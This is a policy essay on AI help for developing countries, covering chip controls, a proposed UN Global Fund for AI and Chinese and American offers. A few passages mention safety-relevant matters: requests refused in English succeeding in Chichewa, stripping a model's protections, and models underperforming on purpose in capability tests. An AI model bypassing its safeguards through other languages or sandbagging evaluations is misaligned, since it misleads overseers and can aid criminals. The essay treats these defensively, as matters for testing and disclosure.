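Miller's explanation is mostly political. A country that builds a nuclear power station attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide. It also has more to lose if it is caught building a bomb, because it could find itself unable to buy fuel. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Israel and Iraq worked on weapons without a power programme, which made their efforts easier to conceal. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian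 cooperation can often hold back developing countries' capacity to make nuclear weapons.

Miller acknowledges that his evidence is limited. There have been so few weapons programmes that his study could easily have missed a real effect. One of his estimates, though statistically unclear, implies 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. He also left out research reactors, so we can learn little from his study about the kind of help that produced India's plutonium.

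These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers counted different things. An inspected power station that depends on imported fuel seems to add little risk. Help with the fuel cycle probably adds much more, as did a research reactor supplied with a promise but no inspections. The evidence on training is weaker because it depends largely on Fuhrmann's broad measure. The lesson for AI is to ask how close each form of help comes to a dangerous capability, and whether the supplier can see what happens to it afterwards.

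### Ranking AI help by risk

Help with AI is too recent for studies like these, so the ranking below, from least added danger to most, is based on how each form of help works.

| Form of help | What it adds to dangerous capability | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Training regulators | Very little | Teach advanced attack methods only to vetted testers |
| Local-language test sets | Very little, unless they include working ways around a model's protections | Warn the developer and allow time for a repair before publishing |
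| Hosted access, where a model runs on its provider's computers | Some, but the provider can stop it | Check who the users are and watch for abuse |
| Shared chips | More, especially for users who already have a model to adapt | Approve projects, limit each user's share and keep records |
| A large training cluster | A lot, because its owner could train a new model without protections | Deliver chips in stages, with inspections between them |
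| The weights (trained parameters) of an unreleased frontier model | The most, and nobody can take them back | Offer hosted access instead |

A test set of nurses' questions poses little risk, but a tester may find that a request the model refuses in English succeeds in Chichewa. Publishing a list of such requests would help criminals. The testers should send the list to the developer first and publish the overall failure rate, which a health ministry needs to decide whether to buy the model.

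With hosted access, the provider receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. The user therefore depends on a supply that can stop, like the imported reactor fuel in Miller's argument. The provider may be slower to act when the user is a government and a good customer. A hospital would still need fair notice before losing access, except in emergencies.

Shared chips need a different kind of control, because the operator of a pool may be unable to see what a user's program is doing. Suppose a regional pool has 200 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. One user with the whole pool would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a proposed threshold for licensing the training of a model, in about five months. If each user were limited to 20 chips, the same training run would take about four years. The limit would barely affect a ministry adapting a small crop-disease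 model.

It does much less to stop someone from adapting a published model for fraud, which takes far less computing. To prevent that, the pool's managers would have to know who their users were and what they were working on. The IAEA's experience shows how easily such a review can become a formality. American officials flagged 1,565 technical cooperation projects between 1998 and 2006 as possible proliferation risks, but Brown and Kaplow report that only 3 percent of the descriptions contained more than a title. A reviewer who knows only that a project is called "language research" doesn't know enough to approve it.

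Large training clusters are more dangerous but also easier to find. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can visit a data centre and count its chips, and a supplier can withhold the next shipment. That makes chips the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. A donor could supply the first tenth of a cluster, monitor who used it for a year, and then decide whether to supply the rest, an option Canada did not have once the CIRUS reactor was running.

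Unlike nuclear material, a model's weights are a file, which a recipient can copy to a thousand other people without losing the original. One recipient's promise to use them peacefully would therefore not prevent misuse by the next. Testing a model before sharing it helps, but it is better at ruling out danger than confirming it. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. So a donor could share a model that failed such tests with some confidence, provided it was not underperforming on purpose, but would not know whether one that passed was dangerous.

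This order changes if the main worry is repression. Recordings of ordinary people speaking a local dialect are useless for building a weapon, and they can help engineers make a telephone service for farmers who cannot read. But they can also help the police turn thousands of intercepted calls into searchable text. Until someone builds a good speech tool for the dialect, the police need human listeners, which limits how many people they can monitor.

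A cap on chips would not prevent this. A donor has to look at the recipient's courts and police, and at whether anyone can challenge an unlawful interception. In a country where nobody can, the donor might pay for written test questions but not for speech recordings. That would be hard on the farmers, and the government might buy a speech tool elsewhere, but it is better than paying for the recordings and hoping the government doesn't misuse them.

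### Would withholding help make anyone safer?

Many of the models that donors might share are already public. Refusing to give Ghana an open-weight model doesn't prevent misuse, because anyone who wants to misuse it can download it, but a clinic without an engineer still can't use it. The case for withholding help is weakest for these models. The nuclear comparison is also least useful here, because plutonium, unlike these models, was never freely available.

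Other kinds of help can still be dangerous even when some models are public. Running thousands of copies of a model for a fraud campaign takes chips, and removing its protections takes at least some skill. Open-weight models also still lag behind the most advanced models. So the availability of open weights supports sharing them and teaching people to use them safely, but it is a poor argument for handing over a large computing cluster or an unreleased model.

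Refusing help can be dangerous, because weak defences in one country harm others. Criminals who take over a ministry's email in Lilongwe can use it to deceive officials in Lusaka. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of these, about 3 percent, affected more than one member state. But attackers often work through hijacked computers in third countries, and a count of victims would not include those.

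Most of the help that strengthens a country's defences is near the top of the table, where the risk is low. Incident teams need training and a way to warn their neighbours, and neither requires a computing cluster for training AI models. A model that finds flaws in software is a more difficult case, because a hospital can use it to repair its systems and a criminal can use it to break into them. Hosted access would be the best compromise. The provider could keep control of the model, run it only on software that the hospital was responsible for, and send the hospital the repairs.

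### Chip controls and the wish to stay ahead

A state that wants to keep its lead in AI has a motive to describe its rivals' progress as dangerous. The World Internet Conference's framework report, whose contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, makes this charge. It says that strategic measures "under the guise of 'technology control'" have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the advantage of the countries that impose them. Chinese technology companies have an interest in ending export controls, but they may still be right about the motive.

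American policy gives them some support. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export office tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, saying it wanted to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). On the same page, the office describes its mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, including "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Washington openly pursues leadership and security as parts of one policy, which makes it very hard for an outsider to tell which of them explains a particular refusal.

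The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It affects developing countries in two main ways. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think that chips sold there may end up in China. A licence is also needed for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that this means considerably more scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

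There is evidence to support the worry about diversion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment uses about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. The estimate supports Chinese critics' claim that the earlier controls leaked badly, but it also gives the United States a reason to close the gaps.

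But part of the burden falls on countries that Washington does not accuse of wanting dangerous AI. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Four of the five newly listed countries are developing countries with economies large enough to make good use of a shared cluster. They would be natural hosts for regional pools, but each would now have to wait for American permission to buy the best American chips.

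The controls are less likely to affect the poorest countries, since a test set and a small rented server need few advanced chips. The remote-access rule could still affect them, however. The embargo list largely targets rivals such as China, but it has long included Somalia and the Central African Republic. A pool in Nairobi might therefore need a licence to give a Somali company a large share of its computing power, even if the company only wanted to forecast droughts.

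The treatment of American companies is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster explains that sales in the five countries are exempt from the new licence if the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can. The United States has legal power over the American company and can punish it if the chips go missing, but a university could offer much the same assurance by accepting inspections, recording the location of every chip and limiting what each user can run. If the United States still preferred its own companies after that, its motive would look much more like commercial advantage than safety.

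## How would a global fund for AI be financed and governed?

Countries that are allowed to buy chips still need money to pay for them, and testing teams need salaries even without chips. The main proposal for meeting these costs is a Global Fund for AI, which António Guterres set out in his July 2025 report on financing AI capacity. Governments, foundations and companies would pay into the fund, which would make grants, first to the countries least prepared for AI. Guterres suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, enough in his view to support a group of countries for two to four years.

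All contributions would be voluntary. Guterres had little choice about that, because the General Assembly had asked him for voluntary options that would complement the UN's existing funds. The request, in the UN's *Objective 5.9*, particularly emphasizes investment from companies and philanthropy.

### Sixteen months as a proposal

Guterres submitted his options for the Assembly's 79th session, which ended in September 2025. He said in a speech published by the United Nations that he would soon begin consulting states and possible funders. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion, the top of his original range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he promised in Shanghai in July to present recommendations for the fund soon.

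When the Bridgetown summit met in November, during the General Assembly's 81st session, allAfrica still described the fund as Guterres's proposal. The UN had expected pledges at the summit, according to Global Issues, but Xinhua's report of the outcome mentions a general appeal for investment and no sum or donor. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the fund.

Support has come mainly from the countries that would receive the money. At Geneva the South Centre asked governments to establish the fund and move on to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". In September the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, endorsed a capacity-building fund in her speech to the General Assembly. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments that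 month and records only hers as backing the fund. The summaries are short, so other leaders may have mentioned it too. South Korea's president instead proposed a Global AI Hub, and India's foreign minister spoke of each country developing its own models.

Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments ranked capacity-building first in UN consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, while most companies, academics and civil society groups put safety first. However, ranking capacity-building first did not commit governments to fund it.

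The United States seems very unlikely to be an early donor. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Neither man was talking about the fund, and paying for testers in Malawi would not control anybody's AI. But Washington may still decline to contribute because the fund would be a UN body for AI.

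### How far the money would go

The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked, or small island states. If the fund were divided equally among them, $1 billion would provide about $11 million per country and $3 billion about $33 million. Spread over four years, that is between $2.7 million and $8.2 million per country a year.

In the earlier incident-reporting example, Malawi's investigators and their equipment cost $2 million a year. The smallest of these grants would cover them and leave $700,000 a year for a server, a national strategy and all the training. The largest would leave $6.2 million a year, which could pay for a serious programme.

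Salaries are a problem at either size because the fund could be time-limited, as Guterres suggests, and close once it has met its goals. In the fifth year Malawi would have to find the $2 million itself or lose the people it had trained. Guterres expects countries to find it easier to get development finance by then. That may be true for a data centre that can charge its users, but an incident team would have no such income.

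Nobody has proposed an equal split. It would be strange, because the UN's list of small island states includes Singapore, which already leads international exercises in testing AI. An advantage of the list is that it includes Barbados, which a rule based on income would exclude. The fund would start with countries in the lowest tiers of AI maturity, so the first round might go to far fewer than 92 countries.

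### Six sources of money

Guterres's report covers six main sources. Some would put cash into the fund, while others would pay for AI work outside it.

| Source | What $1 billion would take | Would the fund get the cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from governments and foundations | Twenty donors giving $50 million each | Yes |
| Contribution on technology transactions | $2 trillion of transactions at 0.05 percent, or $10 trillion at 0.01 percent | Yes |
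| Contribution on digital assets | The same value of trades, if the rates were the same | Yes |
| Co-financing by development banks | $1 billion of loans, which the borrowers repay | No, the banks would lend alongside it |
| Bonds | About $74 million a year from donors for 20 years, at 4 percent interest | Yes, or a separate body would |
| Debt relief | Creditors cancel $1 billion of payments and debtors spend the same on AI | No, it stays in the debtor's budget |

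**Grants** would be the fund's main form of finance. They suit the poorest countries best because countries don't have to repay them, and a government can plan around a grant with an agreed budget. But every donor has to be persuaded to contribute, and persuaded again when the money runs out.

Under the **technology contribution**, a group of large platforms would donate one to five cents on every $100 of "relevant" transactions, a term Guterres does not define. If only a company's own sales counted, a company with $300 billion in revenue would give $150 million a year at the higher rate, and seven such companies would together give slightly over $1 billion. Counting other firms' sales through an app store or payment system would raise more, but the platform keeps only part of the money from those sales.

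Guterres offers two precedents. One is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. That averages about $130 million a year, so at the same pace the AI fund would need nearly eight years to collect $1 billion. The other is the universal service fund, through which telephone companies in many countries pay to connect unprofitable areas. Both depend largely on compulsory charges, so they are better evidence for a small tax than for a donation. Because France taxes air tickets, for example, an airline flying from Paris cannot undercut its rivals by opting out, whereas a technology platform could leave a voluntary consortium at any time.

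The **digital asset contribution** would come from cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services. The percentage is low, but it applies to the value of each trade, most of which the exchange never earns. If an exchange charges a 0.1 percent fee, a 0.05 percent contribution would take half its fee income. The money would also rise and fall with cryptocurrency trading, which makes it a poor way to pay salaries. Guterres argues that the contribution is appropriate partly because blockchains, like AI, need a lot of computing, but that seems unlikely to persuade an exchange to pay for tests in Chichewa.

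Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants, so that, for example, $1 billion of grants and $2 billion of loans made a $3 billion programme. Their engineers and economists also know how to build infrastructure in poor countries. But the United Nations report's warning about low returns in the lowest tiers applies to lenders too, and if a project cannot repay its loan, the debt has to be repaid from the national budget. Any announcement of the total should list the loans separately, or the argument over climate loans will start again.

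**Bonds** would let the fund spend future donations now. The model is the vaccine bonds that help fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank, as treasurer, raises money from investors against those promises. Gavi gets the money at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. According to Guterres's report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

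If the bonds paid 4 percent interest, donors who wanted to give the AI fund $1 billion today would pay about $74 million a year for 20 years, or $1.47 billion in total, before fees. That can be an excellent deal for vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year is protected for years. Guterres thinks AI bonds would suit data centres in particular. A building and its power supply may well last 20 years, but the chips inside will probably be out of date in five or six, and donors would still be paying for them long after that. Bonds make even less sense for testers, whose salaries are due monthly. The main attraction of bonds is that donors' promises are binding, so a new government could not easily cancel them.

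**Debt relief** would work through a swap, in which a creditor cancels a debt and the debtor invests in AI instead. Guterres writes that this would give "immediate fiscal relief". Whether it does depends on the terms. Suppose Malawi owes a foreign government $5 million this year:

- If Malawi would have paid in full and must now spend $5 million on AI, its budget is no better off, though the money stays in the country.
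- If it was close to default and would have managed only $2 million, the swap costs it $3 million more than doing nothing.
- If it would have paid in full and has to spend only $3 million on AI, it gains $2 million for other purposes.

Guterres proposes "equivalent investments", which resembles the first case. A finance minister might reasonably prefer to have the debt cancelled outright and spend the savings on clinics. Creditors also have a reason to like swaps that has little to do with AI. They can claim the full $5 million as help even if they never expected most of it to be repaid.

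### Asking for money while aid budgets fall

Guterres's main model for the fund is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Its recent fundraising is discouraging for anyone trying to start a similar fund. In November 2025 the Global Fund asked donors for $18 billion for three years, and they pledged $11.3 billion, according to i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*.

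The largest donors all pledged less than before. The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the pledging summit, promised £850 million (Global Fund (2025)), which i-Base says was £150 million less than last time. The American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* still called this a pleasant surprise, which shows how low expectations were. It adds that Germany also reduced its commitment. The money may not all arrive, since i-Base reports that a new American health strategy committed the government to honouring only $1 billion of its pledge.

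The European Commission then pledged €700 million to the Global Fund. Health Policy Watch's *EU to Pledge €700 Million to Global Fund, Less Than Previous Years* (2026) calculated that this cut its annual contribution by 26.5 percent, because the Commission planned to spread the money over four years from 2026. A later digest by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gives the period as 2027 to 2029. Over three years, the annual cut would be about 2 percent, since the previous pledge was €715 million. An AI fund should require donors to state the years a pledge covers as well as the amount.

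By April 2026, according to the Observatory, pledges to the health fund had reached $12.64 billion, which left it $5.4 billion short. The health minister who would rather have vaccines than AI could point out that the $3 billion proposed for the AI fund at its most ambitious would fill more than half of that gap. A donor's best answer is that some of the AI money is a debt for risks its own companies create. But the donor would have to accept that it owes this debt, and contributing to a voluntary fund does not require that.

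Critics who call voluntary funding unreliable have strong evidence. Countries that receive about 70 percent of the Global Fund's money for health began 2025 with their grants in full operation. The fund's executive director told its board that from February it had to adapt quickly to US cuts in bilateral health aid, because its programmes and those funded by the United States often depended on each other. An AI testing team could similarly lose its funding halfway through its training.

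The AI fund could limit the damage by waiting to open until donors had committed enough money, and by keeping a reserve. A reserve covering a year of salaries and equipment for forty teams, at $2 million each, would take $80 million, or 8 percent of a $1 billion fund. It would give a country twelve months to find another donor, but would not help if all the donors were cutting at once.

The AI industry has far more money than the fund needs. In New Delhi, Guterres said that the fund's $3 billion target was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true for companies with revenue above $300 billion. The AI cloud deals that companies delayed or cancelled after November's American export rule were worth about four times the target. The European Union's AI investment programme, launched in early 2025, has a goal of €200 billion. The fund's target is small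 compared with these sums, but in an aid budget it has to compete with other needs, such as malaria nets.

### Should AI companies have to pay?

Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the fund would be good for business. The claim has some merit, because AI companies have more potential customers in Malawi if more people there have an internet connection and some training. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

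Companies gain much more from some kinds of capacity than from others. A course that teaches officials to use a company's chatbot may lead to a sale, while a good testing team may advise the ministry not to buy it. If companies choose what to fund based on their own interest, they will probably pay for the course first.

The same problem affects gifts in kind. Guterres suggests that companies could provide computing credits or training at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. A matching service would connect the companies with countries that asked for help. This could be useful, but it is partly a discount for new customers, and the fund should not record it at list price. There is also little evidence that such help works. Guterres's report states that more than 87 percent of officials who took a German training programme "implemented national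 AI strategies" within 18 months. A country normally has one such strategy and many officials, so the figure is weak evidence that the course changed what any of them did.

Companies give money to the UN. Microsoft pledged a multimillion-dollar investment in 2026, and the consultancy EY promised expertise, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft pledges multimillion-dollar investment to establish innovation fund for United Nations*. But Microsoft's money is for modernising the UN's own operations, so it will not pay for capacity in developing countries, such as an incident team in Lilongwe.

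In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would make a legally binding commitment in advance to donate part of any profits that were extraordinarily large relative to the output of the world economy. They argued that the expected cost of signing would be low while such profits were unlikely, and that everyone would benefit if the profits came.

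Suppose a clause required a company to give 1 percent of any profit above 0.1 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $120 billion, and a company that made $220 billion would owe $1 billion. That one payment would cover the smaller version of the AI fund. But the same company would owe nothing in a year when it made $110 billion. The argument for signing was also stronger in 2020 than it is now, because a company that already expects to pass the threshold would be agreeing to give up profit, and its shareholders would notice the loss.

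Governments could make companies pay. If ten companies with $300 billion of revenue each paid a tenth of one percent, they would raise $3 billion a year. The countries where the companies have their headquarters, mainly the United States, could collect the money most easily. Importing countries could put a charge on sales in their own markets, but companies might add it to their prices, so that customers in a country like Barbados would be funding the help meant for them.

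Mia Mottley favours a more direct kind of payment. An interviewer at Bridgetown asked her whether an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents, a system that acts on its own, hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes. That would compensate the bank and give the laboratory a reason to be careful, but the money would come only after somebody had worked out whose agent it was. The fund would pay for the people who trace agents to their laboratories.

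### Who would decide on the grants?

Guterres proposes a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and "other stakeholders", including representatives of recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess each proposal. An advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, without letting commercial interests dominate.

He doesn't say how many seats each group would have or how the committee would vote. When his report considers copying the health fund, it recommends a board with "balanced representation", which sounds more generous to recipients than the steering committee. It is also unclear how much outsiders could check. Contributions and decisions would be public, but the fund would report its spending only as a total, so a journalist in Lilongwe could learn that Malawi had won a grant but not where the money went. That would fall well short of the auditable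 outcomes the South Centre requested.

The rules matter most when donors and applicants disagree. Suppose Malawi applies for $12 million over four years, with $8 million for its investigators, which everyone supports, and $4 million for a small computing centre in Lilongwe. Several donors would rather replace the centre with $1 million to rent computing from a cloud company, because they think the centre would stand idle for much of its first two years. Malawi replies that renting would mean sending patients' records abroad, and that a foreign supplier could cut off its access. Both sides have a reasonable case, although some of the donors are home to cloud companies that could benefit from the rental.

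In a hypothetical steering committee of fifteen, six members represent donors, four represent UN bodies and five come from other groups, including two from recipient countries. The donors could refuse the centre with two more votes if a simple majority decides, and a single donor could refuse it if the committee works by consensus. The technical panel might support the centre, but Guterres's proposal does not settle whether the committee could overrule the panel. Malawi would probably still get its investigators and the cloud contract.

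Under the health fund's method, a committee in Malawi, with members from inside and outside government, would design the programme. Independent experts would review it, and the fund would release the money in stages as Malawi met agreed targets. The fund might pay for rented computing first and promise the $4 million on condition that Malawian teams used at least 70 percent of the hours for a year. This is a sensible way to handle the dispute because it would measure how much computing the teams use, so the two sides would not have to rely on predictions. It does not address Malawi's point about patients' records, so the first year's work would have to use other data.

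If the fund paid each instalment based on how many officials had been trained, a ministry could collect the next one by running large, short courses. A better target would be whether investigators could find faults that outside experts had deliberately put into a test system.

Tying funding to even a good target can penalize the wrong country, because a ministry with four engineers is more likely to miss the target than one with forty, and then loses money that might have helped it catch up. African members of the health fund's board have asked for more flexible controls in fragile settings, according to the African Constituency's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting*.

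Under its rules for risky settings, the health fund can also itself choose the organisations that run a country's grant, after consulting the national committee. In May 2026, the Global Fund applied these rules to 28 countries, and it had lifted them for only four since they began. If Malawi came under a similar rule, a UN agency or a charity might run the computing centre. The money might be safer, but the ministry would learn less, which is a serious drawback for a fund meant to build capacity.

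Despite long experience, the health fund still has trouble finding out what works. Its inspector general audited its independent evaluation service and rated it ineffective. According to the Global Fund's *13th Meeting of the Independent Evaluation Panel* (2026), the inspector general wanted a complete rethink of evaluation instead of small repairs. AI incidents are harder to count than malaria cases, so an AI fund should expect to spend a good deal of its time on evaluation.

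Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on the ozone fund's executive committee. The members try to agree, but if they cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all fourteen voting, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

| Proposal | Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Result |
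|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the centre | 7 | 3 | Fails, because most developed countries oppose it |
| Pay for the centre | 6 | 4 | Passes |
| Pay for rented computing only | 3 | 7 | Fails, because most developing countries oppose it |

Malawi has to win over four donors, and the donors cannot impose the cloud contract unless four developing countries support it. If neither side gets enough votes, Malawi gets no computing until they compromise. They might agree on a centre that Malawi shares with Zambia, though it would be busier. Equal votes make it harder for either side to ignore the other, but they can also delay a decision for a long time.

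This arrangement suits the AI fund best in principle, since rules that recipients helped to make are easier to defend. But it works for the ozone fund partly because the parties to the underlying treaty agree on what each richer member should contribute. In a voluntary fund, a donor that loses a vote can give less the next year, and the other committee members know it. Equal seats would still give Malawi a fair hearing, but probably less power than an equal share of seats would normally bring.

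A fund could combine these designs. Equal groups could agree on the budget and grant rules, technical experts could judge each application, and staged payments could settle some disputes about what a country will use. The committee would then vote on Malawi's computing centre only if the experts could not decide.

### Is another fund necessary?

A new fund needs an office, auditors, application forms and a board, and a small ministry has to learn how they all work. Guterres's own report lists the dangers of too many funds, including duplicated administration and competition for the same donors. It mentions climate finance, where having many separate funds has already caused problems.

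The alternative is to add AI to an existing fund, such as the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals and has a section for digital projects. The UN's advisory body argued in 2024 that funds of this kind struggle to raise money from companies, have little AI expertise, and do not always pay governments directly. The last problem is serious if the aim is to build a team inside a ministry. But an existing fund could hire AI experts and change its payment rules, which would probably be quicker than setting up a new institution. A new fund would also struggle to raise money from companies.

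The size of a new fund is a weak argument for or against it, because nobody knows how much of the announced money will be available. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times Guterres's target. If that money were available, his fund would hardly matter to Africa. But he points out that several such announcements had no clear source of money, and that many cover only one region.

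Guterres also proposes a coordination platform with no money of its own. Donors would meet every quarter to compare plans, use common measures of success and look for projects to finance together. Governments could start the platform with a small staff, even if they never created the fund. It would make it easier to notice, for example, that three donors were paying for the same course in Nairobi while nobody was paying for a tester in Tuvalu. A donor would still have to agree to pay for the tester.

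## Who offers help now, and what do they ask in return?

China, the United States, development banks and technology companies already offer developing countries some help with AI, and some have announced far more money than Guterres hopes to raise for a UN fund. The offers are hard to compare because one supplier counts training places, another counts investments it hopes others will make, and the American programme mainly gives countries a chance to buy things.

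### Courses and free models from China

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024) at a UN meeting organised by China and Zambia. According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), the two countries also chair a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that supports AI capacity-building.

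President Xi Jinping promised at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and that it would open AI centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Arab League, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fortune (2026) reports that he also offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

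If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the G77's 134 members, each would get seven or eight a year. Morocco alone plans to certify forty times as many people as China's total by 2030. Seven well-chosen officials a year could still make a real difference to a country like Malawi if some learned to test models as well as use Chinese ones.

China's open-weight models are probably worth more than the courses. A ministry can download them without asking Beijing for anything. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a figure of nearly a billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. It also reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ranked third on one index, behind two of Anthropic's models.

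Kimi K3 is hard to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if engineers compress each one to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A tier 0 country would have to pay someone to host it, quite possibly abroad. A smaller open model that fits on one chip would be a more realistic gift.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

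On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No Western or strongly Western-aligned country signed, according to India's World. Eight more states, including Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam and Dominica, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

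Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the signing. According to an article-by-article review by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), its founding agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help with capacity-building, align technical standards and encourage open-source work. Its stated purposes include addressing AI's risks together. But any state may apply and the agreement sets no entry requirements, so a government doesn't have to adopt a safety rule to join.

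Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 could make a decision. On paper, these rules give recipients more power than they would have on the UN fund's proposed steering committee.

Funding may matter more than voting power. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. The governing council can also accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals. If most of the money for courses and computing came from China, a majority of poorer members could vote for a programme and still be unable to pay for it. The organisation could start very small, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications.

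In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that China, in return for its help, gains a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. She expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that officials trained in one approach to AI governance may come to treat it as normal practice.

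These are reasonable predictions, but there is little evidence yet of what membership will bring. Blablová herself thinks WAICO is mostly a new name for what China was already doing with individual countries. When asked in July whether UN bodies would work with WAICO, Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency said they would be partners, then added, "We will observe, we will wait and see" (富 (2026), in *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries*).

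### The American export programme

The United States offers AI mainly as a product. Under an executive order of July 2025, companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, together called a stack, and the government promotes the packages abroad. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, explained the aim at the New Delhi summit in February 2026: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

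IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the program by July, three times as many as it expected. In November the department chose the first 33 packages, and from 30 November companies could apply for help with particular sales for which there was known demand abroad, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) reports that being chosen doesn't guarantee a company federal support, since any assistance is conditional.

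Under the American AI Exports Program, the buyer pays, perhaps with an American loan, and gets technology that works together and a seller backed by the US government. That could suit Indonesia, which has customers for a large data centre. It offers much less to Malawi, where few companies expect to make a profit. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme may approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway, in which case it would add little capacity even in Indonesia.

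The security measures are useful, but they mostly protect a system from theft and attack. They don't test whether the model gives safe medical advice in Chichewa, so a ministry buying the system would have to write that test into the contract.

### Smaller grants and larger announcements

Britain and Canada put more emphasis on safety in the help they offer. In November 2023 the British government announced an £80 million collaboration on AI for development with Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Gates Foundation and others, to which Britain would contribute £38 million. Its goals included support for at least eight responsible-AI laboratories at African universities and sound AI regulation in at least ten countries. The Canadian centre had already helped set up such laboratories, including one in Kumasi, Ghana.

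This is close to the kind of help a safety agreement would need, but the sum is small. Britain has since decided to cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, and ending a programme that pays researchers' salaries is harder than starting one.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026, aiming to raise $1 billion a year for ten years. UNDP (2026) says they will start in five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, they plan to look for ways AI could increase productivity, develop projects to the point where investors can finance them, and connect investors with the government.

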